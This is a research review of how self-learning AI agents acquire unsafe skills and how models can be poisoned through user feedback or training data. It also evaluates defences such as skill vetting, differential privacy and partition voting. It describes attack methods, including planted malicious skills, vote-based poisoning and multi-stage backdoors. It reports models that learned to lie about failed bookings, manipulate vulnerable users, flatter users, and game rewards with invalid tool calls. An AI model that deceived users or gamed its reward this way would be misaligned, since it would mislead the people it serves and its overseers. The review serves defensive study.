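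The experiment covered 21 combinations of four agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw) and several learning methods, all on the model MiniMax-M2.7. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved one in a new session, and 15 caused harm there.

Learning increased the agent's completion rate for harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations, and for malicious tasks in 17. Three of the four exceptions for malicious tasks were on Codex, which completed 65% of them even without learning. A developer who compared methods only by usefulness could easily choose a dangerous one. On OpenClaw, for example, AutoSkill was the most useful method, but it also raised the completion rate for malicious tasks from 44% to 65%.

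The way the test defined success explains part of this. EvoSkill learns from failures, and the test counted a malicious task as a failure if the agent did not complete the harmful objective. EvoSkill therefore treated refusals as mistakes to correct, and agents completed more malicious tasks with it (71–84%) than with any other method. A company could avoid this by never counting a refusal as a failure. That wouldn't solve the whole problem, because AutoSkill learns from every task regardless of outcome, and it still caused harm in 15–29% of new-session tasks, depending on the agent.

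Harm in the new session came mostly from the malicious tasks. When Mao and colleagues replaced them with harmless ones, the average harm rate fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. A few malicious tasks may be enough to cause much of the harm, since in two combinations the rate rose from 16.0% to 35.3% after three malicious tasks and reached 41.3% after nine. The 16% starting point is odd because the same combinations averaged only 4% when they learned from harmless tasks alone, so the early jump is probably more reliable than the exact rates. Mixing harmless tasks into the same updates did not remove the unsafe skills.

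### What SafeEvolve recovered and what it cost

SafeEvolve, a defence by Mao and colleagues, checks each skill when the agent writes it and again when the agent uses it. In the first check, a critic model reads the skill and its history, gives the skill a risk score and marks the unsafe parts. A second model may delete or narrow those parts but cannot add text. If the repaired skill still loads and has a lower risk score, it replaces the original. Otherwise the original goes into the library with its risk score attached.

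When the agent later looks for a skill, SafeEvolve ranks the candidates by estimated usefulness minus risk. If a task ends in harm, SafeEvolve adds a mark against every skill the agent retrieved for that task, and it retires any skill with enough marks. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, accepts a repair only if the skill still works on a small set of harmless tasks.

The researchers tested both versions on OpenClaw with two learning methods. The table shows their combined results on the harmless tasks in the new session.

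| Defence | Retrieved an unsafe skill | Caused harm | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |
| SecureClaw | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| Usefulness signals only | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |

According to the paper's abstract, SafeEvolve kept usefulness within 0.4 points, but that figure is for the learning period. In the new session, SafeEvolve lowered usefulness by 12.7 points. SafeEvolve-UP recovered 11.3 of those points and lost little of the protection.

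SecureClaw, an existing tool that applies fixed security rules to OpenClaw, did better than SafeEvolve-UP on both harm and usefulness. Of the 150 tasks in the table, SafeEvolve caused harm in six and SecureClaw in seven, but SecureClaw completed 29 more tasks. SafeEvolve's clearer advantage is that the agent retrieved unsafe skills much less often, which could matter where SecureClaw's rules don't apply. Neither made the agent much less willing to do malicious tasks when asked directly. It completed 66% of these with SafeEvolve and 67% with SecureClaw, compared with 70% without a defence.

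### Skills copied from hostile examples

Agents often write a new skill by imitating ones they have retrieved. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can exploit this even if the agent never runs the attacker's skill. The attacker publishes an ordinary-looking skill with harmful code presented as a required part of the file. The agent reads it as an example, copies the harmful code into its own new skill, then saves and runs that new skill.

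Wu and colleagues added eight such skills to a library of 232 harmless ones and gave six models 153 programming tasks. The models wrote a new malicious skill on 20.3–41.8% of the tasks, leaving the library with roughly five to nine times as many malicious skills as the attacker had planted. DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied the harmful code on 11.1% of tasks even without the text that presented the code as required. When the attacker reworded the descriptions to suit one type of task, the highest rate was 86.7% (13 of only 15 tasks).

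The agents had to write a new tool for every task rather than run an existing one, so the copying rate would probably be lower for an agent that writes skills only occasionally.

Removing the attacker's skills did not always help. Wu and colleagues ran five more rounds, replacing half of the rest of the library each time with skills the agent had just written. Three of the six models were still producing malicious skills at the end, and Qwen3-Coder-Next did so on 68% of tasks. The researchers describe the spread with a formula like the one for an infectious disease:

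ρ = c × q × φ

Here c is the chance that the agent copies the harmful code from a skill it has retrieved, q is the number of times per round that it retrieves the skill, and φ is the share of new skills that enter the library. If c is 0.6, q is 4 and φ is 0.5, each malicious skill produces 1.2 more on average, so the infection spreads. DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied the code most readily, but its infection died out because its skills were too specialised for the agent to retrieve on other tasks. The formula had predicted that it would spread. Wu and colleagues think that the specialised copies crowded one another out of the search results, an effect the formula leaves out.

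*EvoSkill Injection* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on an agent's skill library through conversation. Despite the title, the researchers did not test the EvoSkill method. The attacker feeds the agent a conversation in which the assistant appears to have given a harmful answer, and the user praises the answer and asks the agent to save the approach. With up to four attempts, the simplest form of the attack planted a harmful skill in 51.6% of cases on AutoSkill running GPT-4o-mini. The rates of 43.5%, 54.6% and 49.9% in the paper's introduction come from a longer version that also tried to make the skills worse and reinforce them.

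The researchers then sent harmless-looking requests related to the planted skills. Harmful replies rose from 6.5% to 19.2% with AutoSkill, from 5.5% to 32.5% with Voyager, and from 8.8% to 15.2% with ExpeL. ExpeL also refused 51.0% of the requests, up from 16.2%, so the attack made it less useful as well as less safe. The attack would be harder if a product built skills only from its own logs, because users cannot normally write the assistant's side of a conversation.

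### What a signature on a skill should mean

In both attacks, the agent itself wrote the harmful skill, so a signature identifying it as the author would be valid. Tracking lineage would help against EvoMal if the software had labelled the planted skill as external, because the copy would inherit that label. It would not help with the refund lesson, which had no outside source.

Wu and colleagues suggest that a signature should instead show that a curator has approved the skill. The agent could retrieve only approved skills, and any new ones it wrote would stay in quarantine until approved. They prove that malicious copies written by the agent could not spread under this rule, as long as nobody can forge the signature and the agent cannot get its own skills approved. If the curator approved a planted skill by mistake, the agent could still copy it, but the copies would stay in quarantine.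 The guarantee is supported by a proof rather than an experiment, and the agent can't benefit from its own lessons until someone has reviewed them.

The curator would also need to recognise a bad skill. A code scanner caught 85% of the malicious copies, but only 7% after a one-line change to how the code sent data. A list of known malicious names caught none, because the agent chose new names. Human reviewers may struggle too. Mao and colleagues used a model to score how legitimate the unsafe step in a skill would look to a reviewer, and it typically gave about 4 out of 5.

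### Limits with some experimental support

A company can test a skill before the agent saves it by running the same task with and without the skill. Mao and colleagues found their failure patterns this way, using a harmless task. To test the bank-details procedure, the company could simulate payments to several suppliers, including one whose web page shows a false account number. If the assistant pays the wrong account only when it has the skill, the company should reject the skill.

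Researchers have tested parts of this. Without its deletion step at the time of writing, SafeEvolve produced 11 harmful results out of 150, up from 6. SafeEvolve-UP's trial on harmless tasks helped preserve usefulness but was not designed to detect harm. Shao and colleagues recommend scanning new tools for security flaws before saving them, but did not test this. A scan would miss the cases in which a sound tool became dangerous because of how the agent used it, so they also suggest a second check each time the agent uses a tool.

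Researchers have tested separating facts from rules only as an instruction to the model. Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as references and make their own decisions. Attack success on the coding agent fell from 20.6% to 13.1%, and unsafe choices in the feedback experiment fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. Both rates remained far above those measured without memory. Wu and colleagues got much better results by giving the agent a narrower instruction to distrust demands inside retrieved code and write only what the task needed. This kept the rate of malicious skills at or below 6.7% in every test and did not significantly reduce task completion. Kim and colleagues' two defensive prompts reduced harmful replies but did not stop the agent from storing harmful skills.

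A stricter approach would store facts separately from the lessons drawn from them. The agent could save "Customers who received refunds gave high ratings" as a fact, but a manager would have to approve "offer refunds" before the agent could act on it. None of the four teams reports testing this.

Skills can also expire, either on a set date or when there is evidence against them. SafeEvolve retires skills after harmful results, but this reduced the number of tasks completed. Without retirement, the share of tasks completed rose from 40.7% to 60.7%, while harmful results rose only from six to eight out of 150. Retirement also depends on someone noticing the harm. Hermes archives unused skills after 90 days, but Mao and colleagues' test sequences were too short to trigger this. An expiry date alone would not stop EvoMal, because each copy is a new skill with a new date. The copy would have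 to inherit the expiry date of the skill it came from.

### Limits that still need a direct test

A skill should have no wider permissions than the task that produced it. If the assistant wrote a skill while looking up delivery terms, the skill should be able to read web pages but not make payments. The software could record which tools, data and recipients the original task was allowed to use, then let the skill use only those that the current task also allows. Of Mao and colleagues' 25 sequences, this would suit the eight in which a skill drops a limit on the original task's data or powers. But it would not stop the script that sent private settings to an outside address, because the user had allowed that transfer in the original task. None of the four teams reports testing such a rule.

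Reviewing skills before they are shared would limit how many people a bad skill can reach. Wu and colleagues' proof supports this in principle, and Jiang and colleagues tested community approval of shared knowledge, but neither group measured how well people spot unsafe skills. Reviewers would be more likely to spot an unsafe skill if they saw its admission test results and a list of its permissions as well as its text.

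Finally, a company should retest the whole library after adding to it, because skills that are safe alone can be harmful together. For example, an agent could leak customer records if one skill collects them and another sends reports to an outside address. A library of 200 skills has 19,900 pairs, so testing every combination is impractical. The company could keep a fixed set of harmless and harmful requests and run the agent on them after each batch of new skills. If the agent's behaviour gets worse, the company can roll back that batch.

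The experiments used repeated tests of this kind to measure the problem, not to defend against it. Shao and colleagues checked the customer-service agent every ten rounds and could see when it changed. A company running the same checks could have removed the lesson about refunds soon afterwards. It is unknown whether the agent would then have learned the lesson again from the next generous customer. Chen and colleagues surveyed 683 papers and found little evidence on how repaired agents behave once they resume learning.

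## How user feedback can corrupt a model that trains on it

Bad lessons can also end up in the weights of the accounts assistant's model if the developer trains the model on how employees respond to the assistant's work. Suppose employees approve payments faster when the assistant leaves out its warnings, and the developer counts each approval as a sign of good work. The next version of the model may give fewer warnings at every company that uses it, including companies where employees read the warnings.

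### From a click to a change in the weights

Training on user feedback changes a model's weights differently depending on what the user provides. If a user corrects an answer, the developer can train the model to imitate the corrected version, a method called supervised fine-tuning. A rating or an acceptance doesn't include a better answer to imitate, so the developer has to turn it into a score.

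In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, software scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come directly from what the user did or from a reward model, a second model that developers train to predict which answers people prefer. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how the reward model's scores slowly change the weights over many rounds.

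Preference training skips the reward model. One version, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. For a prompt x and an answer y, it compares the model in training, π, with the model it started from, π_ref:

r = log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

The value r is positive if training has made the answer more likely. KTO then tries to reduce

loss = 1 − σ(f × β × (r − z₀))

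where f is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, z₀ measures how far the model has moved from its starting point overall, β sets how strongly the rating counts, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Reducing the loss raises r for answers that users liked and lowers it for answers they disliked. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is true or who rated it. A related method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected.

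Each update changes many weights slightly, and later updates change the same weights again. A developer who keeps every rating can search the records for suspicious ones, but deleting a rating doesn't remove its effect on the weights. An auditor can test how the model behaves, but has to guess which questions would reveal a problem.

### Products that learn from their users

Cursor, a code editor, trains its models on users' reactions several times a day. Its Tab feature suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the training with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

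0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets more reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Training makes each suggestion more or less likely in proportion to its reward. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

Tab handled over 400 million requests a day at the time, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data for the next. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Users therefore probably accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore.

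By March 2026, Cursor was using a similar method for Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor could release a new version as often as every five hours, after testing it for serious regressions. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

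GitHub collects a wider range of material for its Copilot assistant, including prompts, surrounding code, outputs that users accepted or modified, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It announced that from 24 April 2026 it would train on individual users' interactions unless they opted out. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) excludes business accounts and the stored contents of private repositories from training, but not what individual users type or receive while working in those repositories.

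These signals are easy to collect but can be hard to interpret. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's system. The imitation counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. If a programmer stops to answer the phone, it may therefore record a rejection of correct code.

### What one user can do with prompts and votes

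*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes how a user can plant a falsehood in a model by rating its answers, even though the model writes them. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and give a false statement for heads or an ordinary one for tails, then upvotes the false statement whenever it appears. If the developer trains on those votes, the model may repeat the falsehood to other users whose prompts don't mention a coin.

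The coin flip lets the attacker get the false statement from the model some of the time, which matters because the attacker needs an example to upvote and the model would have little left to learn if it already made the statement every time. GPT-5 gave the requested false statement in 43% of trials, and Zephyr-7B, the small open model used for the main training experiments, did so in 68%. The attacker can also add a question that future users are likely to ask, such as "What is a Wag?", which ties the falsehood more closely to that question.

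Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B with KTO on 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 were part of the attack and the rest came from a public dataset of ordinary preferences. They tried to implant knowledge of a made-up African animal called a wag, false financial news, and a habit of writing code that turns off a security check when it connects to a website. At the rate Zephyr produced false answers, an attacker would need about 300 prompts to obtain 200 of them.

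| Implanted content | Poisoned option chosen in a two-way choice | Effect on open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional animal | 65% | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 80.7% | No clear effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% contained the insecure setting |

Before training, the model chose the fictional animal 5% of the time and the false news 34% of the time. Training changed these rates a lot, but random guessing between two options would give 50%. The model stopped rejecting the animal but did not reliably treat it as real. When asked an open question, it generally gave its original answer. Even with 10,000 ratings, half of them part of the attack, only 16% of the open-ended answers were poisoned.

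The insecure code is more worrying because it appeared in ordinary programming answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to replace a fact. Scores on a general-knowledge test barely changed in any of the experiments, so a developer who checked only general ability would probably miss the attack.

Adding ordinary feedback diluted the attack less than one might expect. In the financial-news experiment, 100 poisoned ratings had a statistically significant effect, and the model still chose the false news 73% of the time when the researchers mixed those ratings with 10,000 ordinary ones. But the ordinary ratings mostly concerned other subjects. In a popular product, many people would ask about the stock market and upvote correct answers. Correct ratings on the same question might weaken the attack, as correct records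 about the same patient greatly weakened the MINJA attack on agent memory, but Hillel and colleagues didn't test this.

The researchers also simulated the votes rather than having a user cast them in a live service. A program paired prompts with prepared answers and assigned the ratings, and the researchers checked separately that models would produce such answers. A real service might limit how many ratings it uses from one account or discard prompts about coin flips. Under DPO, the effects were much weaker than under KTO, at 11% on two-way choices and 5% on open questions, though the paper describes them as comparable. The experiment shows that votes can implant behaviour in a small model under favourable conditions, but not that one person could do this to a commercial model.

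Microsoft's chatbot Tay, often cited as an early case of users corrupting a model, is weak evidence about changes to a model's weights. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within about a day, after it posted racist messages. Some of these messages were text that users had told Tay to repeat, which requires no training. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability but did not publish a full technical explanation.

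### When honest feedback rewards the wrong thing

Feedback can be unsafe to train on even when no attacker is involved. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, distinguish backdoors, which change a model's behaviour only under certain conditions, from a general drift away from its safety training. They found that entirely harmless training examples can cause such drift. Ratings can also be misleading, because people may reward a wrong answer for being pleasant or convenient.

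In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with KTO on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and the user could not see the failure. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

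In a therapy setting, some simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these vulnerable users while giving the rest appropriate advice. This selective behaviour resembles a backdoor, although nobody planted it. It makes ordinary testing less useful, because a tester who doesn't resemble the vulnerable users will see nothing wrong.

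Williams and colleagues found that adding safety examples to the training improved the model's scores on safety tests but didn't remove much of the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

All the users in the study were language models, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. The background text for vulnerable users also implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which probably made them easier to identify than real people would be. The study showed that training could produce targeted manipulation, but not how often this would happen in a real product.

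OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, but had to withdraw it because the model flattered its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

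The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account shows that the ratings alone were responsible. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

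The checks before release failed partly because they used evidence similar to the user feedback in training. OpenAI gave the new model to a small group of users, who seemed to like it, and the automated tests of its behaviour looked good. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive results. If training on users' approval makes a model worse, a trial that measures approval will tend to favour the worse model.

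Cursor encountered smaller versions of the same problem. It originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor corrected the first problem by counting invalid calls as failures, and the second by changing the reward after monitoring showed that Composer was making fewer edits.

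Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder when real people judge the work, because they notice when the agent hasn't helped. That seems right when a programmer asks for code and receives none. The argument is less convincing when the user can't see the failure, as in the booking experiment, or when the harm appears long after the rating. For example, a security flaw can stay in accepted code for months, and Cursor would have counted that edit as a success.

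### Whether 250 bad examples are enough

In one kind of attack, a few bad examples can corrupt a model even when it trains on a huge amount of data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, and was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

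The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and the amount of clean data made little difference. Continued training on clean data did gradually weaken a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German.

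The figure of 250 doesn't apply directly to feedback training, because Souly and colleagues' attacker wrote the training text, whereas a person who votes can only choose among answers the model produces. When Hillel and colleagues put false statements about the fictional animal straight into the training data, the model repeated them in 93% of open-ended answers. With the same number of poisoned examples from the coin-flip attack, it generally did not repeat them at all.

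The attacker's goal also matters. A rare trigger phrase hardly ever appears in clean data, so almost nothing in training contradicts the attack, but an attacker who wants to change the answer to a common question has to compete with feedback from everyone else who asks it. The training process may matter too. Jackson and colleagues say that feedback from real users is so noisy that Composer needs large batches of it to improve, so a few hundred votes might have little effect there, though nobody at Cursor reports testing this.

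Edits are closer to the situation that Souly and colleagues studied. A user who edits an answer writes part of the text, and if the developer trains the model to imitate the result, that user directly controls a training example. Developers who accept both edits and votes should therefore treat edits as more powerful than votes.

### Attacks spread over several training stages

Most companies train a model in stages, often first on examples to imitate and then on people's preferences. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an attacker poisons the data for more than one stage. They tried to make four models, with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters, comply with harmful requests that ended in a particular phrase.

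Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples in the first stage produced a backdoor that worked over 90% of the time. Clean preference training suppressed the backdoor without removing it. Its success rate fell to nearly zero, but a small amount of poison in the preference data brought it back. A developer who tested the model after clean preference training would have wrongly concluded that the attack had failed.

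On the smallest model, with DPO as the second stage, the results were:

| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues describe the second and third rows as the same total budget split in different ways, but the percentages refer to different datasets, so they don't represent the same number of examples. The improvement from 92.8% to 100% is also modest.

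Poisoning both stages together made a much bigger difference when the second stage used a reward model and reinforcement learning. Poisoning either stage alone had almost no effect, even when the attacker corrupted 5% of the reward model's data, but poisoning both succeeded on the larger models. Sanderson and colleagues use the term "single-attacker illusion" for the misleading result of testing each stage separately.

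Despite that name, the strongest results come from one attacker who uses the same trigger phrase at both stages. When two uncoordinated attackers used different phrases, the later attack dominated, although with reinforcement learning both had little effect. A clean round of DPO between the two poisoned stages largely suppressed the first backdoor, and the poisoned reward model could not restore it.

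One user could still influence both training stages if a developer trains a model to imitate edited answers and then trains it on ratings. GitHub collects both kinds of data, although its announcement doesn't specify how it uses each. The user could put the trigger into edited code and later upvote answers that respond to it. Sanderson and colleagues' attacker had more freedom, because they could swap the preferred and rejected answers in the training data. To find out whether votes are dangerous, a developer should still test them on a model that has already learned from users' edits, since a test on a clean model could miss a backdoor that the votes would revive.

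## Limiting what training on user interaction can change

A developer who never trains a model on users' behaviour doesn't have to worry about poisoned votes or misleading approvals. Looser policies let the model learn more from its users but also give them more ways to damage it.

### How far feedback can reach

The strictest policy is to keep the weights fixed and let the agent learn only through its memory. The accounts assistant could still save a supplier's delivery terms, and someone could delete them. No user could change the model for other companies, although memory poisoning would remain possible. The developer would give up improvements like those Cursor reported making to its suggestions.

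A developer can also train a separate adapter for each user and load it only for that user's requests. If one employee's approvals teach the assistant to leave out warnings, other employees still see the warnings, and deleting that employee's adapter reverses the change. But one person's feedback is sparse and noisy, so the adapter may not improve much, and a useful correction from one user can't help anyone else.

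Separate adapters also don't protect users from their own feedback. In Williams and colleagues' simulated therapy sessions, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the users who rewarded it. An adapter trained on one such user could learn to do the same, with no other users' feedback to counteract it. The isolation ends if the developer merges adapters into a shared model or lets people exchange them. Li and colleagues describe attackers who publish backdoored adapters for others to download.

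A third policy limits training to a named behaviour. For example, everyone's feedback could train a small component that only decides whether a code editor shows a suggestion. The worst an attacker could then do is make the editor show too many suggestions or too few, but the developer gives up any improvement in the suggestions themselves. Training the whole model on feedback about one subject is much less safe, because the new weights can affect everything else the model does.

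The loosest of these policies is to train a shared model on many users' feedback and review each version before release. Each correction can then help or harm every user. The developer can reduce the risk of harm with an influence bound, which limits how much a few users can change the model.

### Caps on each user's contribution

The simplest way to limit an account's influence is to cap the number of examples taken from it. Suppose 10,000 users supply 50,000 ratings, and the developer counts at most five from each. One account then supplies no more than 0.01% of the data. An attacker would need 40 accounts to supply the 200 poisoned ratings that Hillel and colleagues used in their main experiments, whereas one account could supply them all without the cap.

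This helps only if accounts are hard to get. At £1 each, 40 accounts would cost £40. The developer could count only paying customers, or treat accounts that share a payment card as one user, but either step would also exclude some genuine feedback.

The cap on each account's ratings also has to apply over time. A developer who releases a new version every five hours, as Cursor has done, trains on nearly five batches a day. A cap of five ratings per batch would let one account supply about 24 ratings a day and reach 200 within nine days. A cap also doesn't limit how much the model changes in response to the feedback it receives, and edits can change it more than votes.

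### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change a model. Researchers developed it to keep models from revealing that data, but the limit also makes a model hard for one person to poison.

Let M be the training process, D the training data, and D′ the same data with one user's contributions changed. Let S be any set of possible results, such as all models that recommend turning off a security check. User-level differential privacy requires that

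P(M(D′) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D) is in S) + δ

Here e is about 2.718, ε controls the strength of the protection, and δ is a small allowance for cases where the main limit fails. A smaller ε gives more protection but requires more noise in training, as *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

If k users are hostile, the factor becomes e^(kε). *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) also shows how the allowance grows:

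P(M(D′) is in S) ≤ e^(kε) × P(M(D) is in S) + δ × (1 − e^(kε)) / (1 − e^ε)

Suppose that without any attackers, training would have a 1% chance of producing the insecure model. With three hostile users and ε = 1, the factor is e³ ≈ 20.1, so the chance could rise to about 20%. The allowance becomes 11.1 × δ, which is negligible if δ is 0.00001. With five hostile users, the factor is 148, which puts the limit above 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

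| Hostile users (k) | Factor at ε = 0.1 | Factor at ε = 1 | Factor at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 2,981 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 20.1 | 26 billion |
| 10 | 2.7 | 22,026 | over 10³⁴ |

The last column matters because researchers who train language models with differential privacy often use values that high. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) uses 8 and 16, and protects individual text sequences rather than users, so a person who contributes 50 sequences would count as 50 hostile contributors. Such settings might still protect privacy in practice, but they give no useful limit on poisoning.

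The losses also add up when a developer trains repeatedly. By simple addition, a user whose feedback enters ten updates, each with ε = 0.1, can have as much influence as a single update with ε = 1 would allow. A service that updates its model several times a day would quickly use up a strict limit.

Actual attacks may do less damage than the formula permits. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) tested attacks and found that their effect fell short of the theoretical limit, although protection weakened as the attacker poisoned more data. A developer could reasonably treat differentially private training as a partial defence even where the guarantee is weak.

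The training software works out how each contribution would change the weights, shrinks any change above a set size, and adds random noise to the total. However, the noise makes the model less useful. *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues, 2025) reports less efficient learning and lower final accuracy. *DP-SelFT* (2026) finds that the loss of usefulness is still substantial in many cases, despite recent improvements. In one comparison on school maths problems, five passes of ordinary training raised a model's score by 7.9 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for five passes of private training at ε = 8.

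### Voting among separately trained models

Partition voting limits the influence of hostile users by training each model on only some users' data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced the method for image classifiers. To adapt it to user feedback, a developer could assign each account to one of 100 groups, train a model on each group's data alone, and let the 100 models vote on every answer.

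Suppose 70 models choose the supplier's usual account and 30 choose another. An attacker who controls one group can, at worst, move its vote from the first option to the second, which narrows the gap by two. After 19 such changes, the vote is

70 − 19 = 51 against 30 + 19 = 49

The usual account still wins. A twentieth change would produce a 50–50 tie, which could go either way depending on the tie-breaking rule. In general, if V₁ and V₂ are the votes for the top two options, the result survives k changed groups when

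V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

The gap here is 40 votes, which is enough for k = 19 (which requires 39) but not for k = 20 (which requires 41). If hostile users reached at most 19 groups, the same option would have won without them, and the developer doesn't need to know which groups they reached.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Each user's data goes to only one group, and other people's data cannot change the assignment.
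- The models train separately, from a starting model that the attacker has not corrupted.
- Training on the same data always produces the same model, which requires a fixed order of examples and fixed random settings.
- The attacker's accounts fall into no more than k groups.

The last assumption may fail if accounts are cheap, because an attacker with 20 accounts could reach 20 groups. Using more groups would force the attacker to reach more of them, but each model would have less data to learn from. On images of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee that at least half of the test results would stay the same even if an attacker inserted more than 500 images. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of photographs, they could guarantee this for only nine inserted images.

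Better general guarantees may not exist. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that partition voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection if its models learn as efficiently as possible from their data. The argument depends on an unproven conjecture.

Voting is harder with language models because they write one token at a time, and each token affects all later ones. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have separately trained models vote on each token or on a whole phrase. They split 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 groups of 100 and trained a separate adapter for a 1-billion-parameter model on each group. For the median test request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the system choose a different valid tool call.

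That is close to the maximum of 250, so the models were nearly unanimous on at least half of the requests. But they chose the correct tool only 67% of the time, up from 40% before training, and the guarantee applies equally to unanimous answers that are wrong. Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor also raised the time per request from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Running them all at once would remove the delay but require far more hardware, and either option would be expensive for a company with a much larger model.

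The guarantees were weaker when Ghitu and Wicker trained three models on people's preferences, using 20 groups. With one poisoned example, the basic voting method guaranteed that about the first six tokens of an answer would stay the same. With nine, it guaranteed fewer than one token on average. Even so, when the researchers ran a real attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data, it succeeded less often against the voting models than against a single model in every comparison, and the highest success rate fell from 48.9% to 5.7%. Poison on that scale would almost certainly have reached all 20 groups, so the formula doesn't explain this protection.

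### Training on comparisons alone

*Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau et al., 2026) presents BBoxER, a training method that limits how much information from users' data can enter a model. BBoxER makes a small change to the model's weights and compares the new version with an earlier one. In a live service, users could vote for the version they prefer. BBoxER keeps only the result of each comparison and uses it to choose the next change. After 300 two-way comparisons, the users' data has contributed at most 300 bits of information.

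The paper's robustness theorem limits the chance that an attacker changes the final model:

P(final model changes) ≤ (2m + 1)b / √(2sπ)

In this formula, s is the number of independent preferences in each comparison, m is the largest number of them that the attacker can change each time, b is the number of comparisons, and π is the usual constant, about 3.14.

An attacker who controls m votes can reverse a comparison only if the honest result is within m votes of a tie. There are 2m + 1 such results. The proof multiplies that number by an upper bound on the probability of each result, then by b because the attacker gets b chances.

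Suppose 100 million people vote in each of 100 comparisons, and an attacker controls ten votes each time. The limit is

(2 × 10 + 1) × 100 / √(2 × 100,000,000 × π) = 2,100 / 25,066 ≈ 8.4%

The printed formula seems too low by a factor of two. The proof puts the chance of any exact vote count at no more than 1/√(2sπ), which is 4% for 100 voters. But if 100 people vote at random, the chance of a 50–50 split is about 8%. Doubling the bound corrects this and raises the limit in the example to about 17%.

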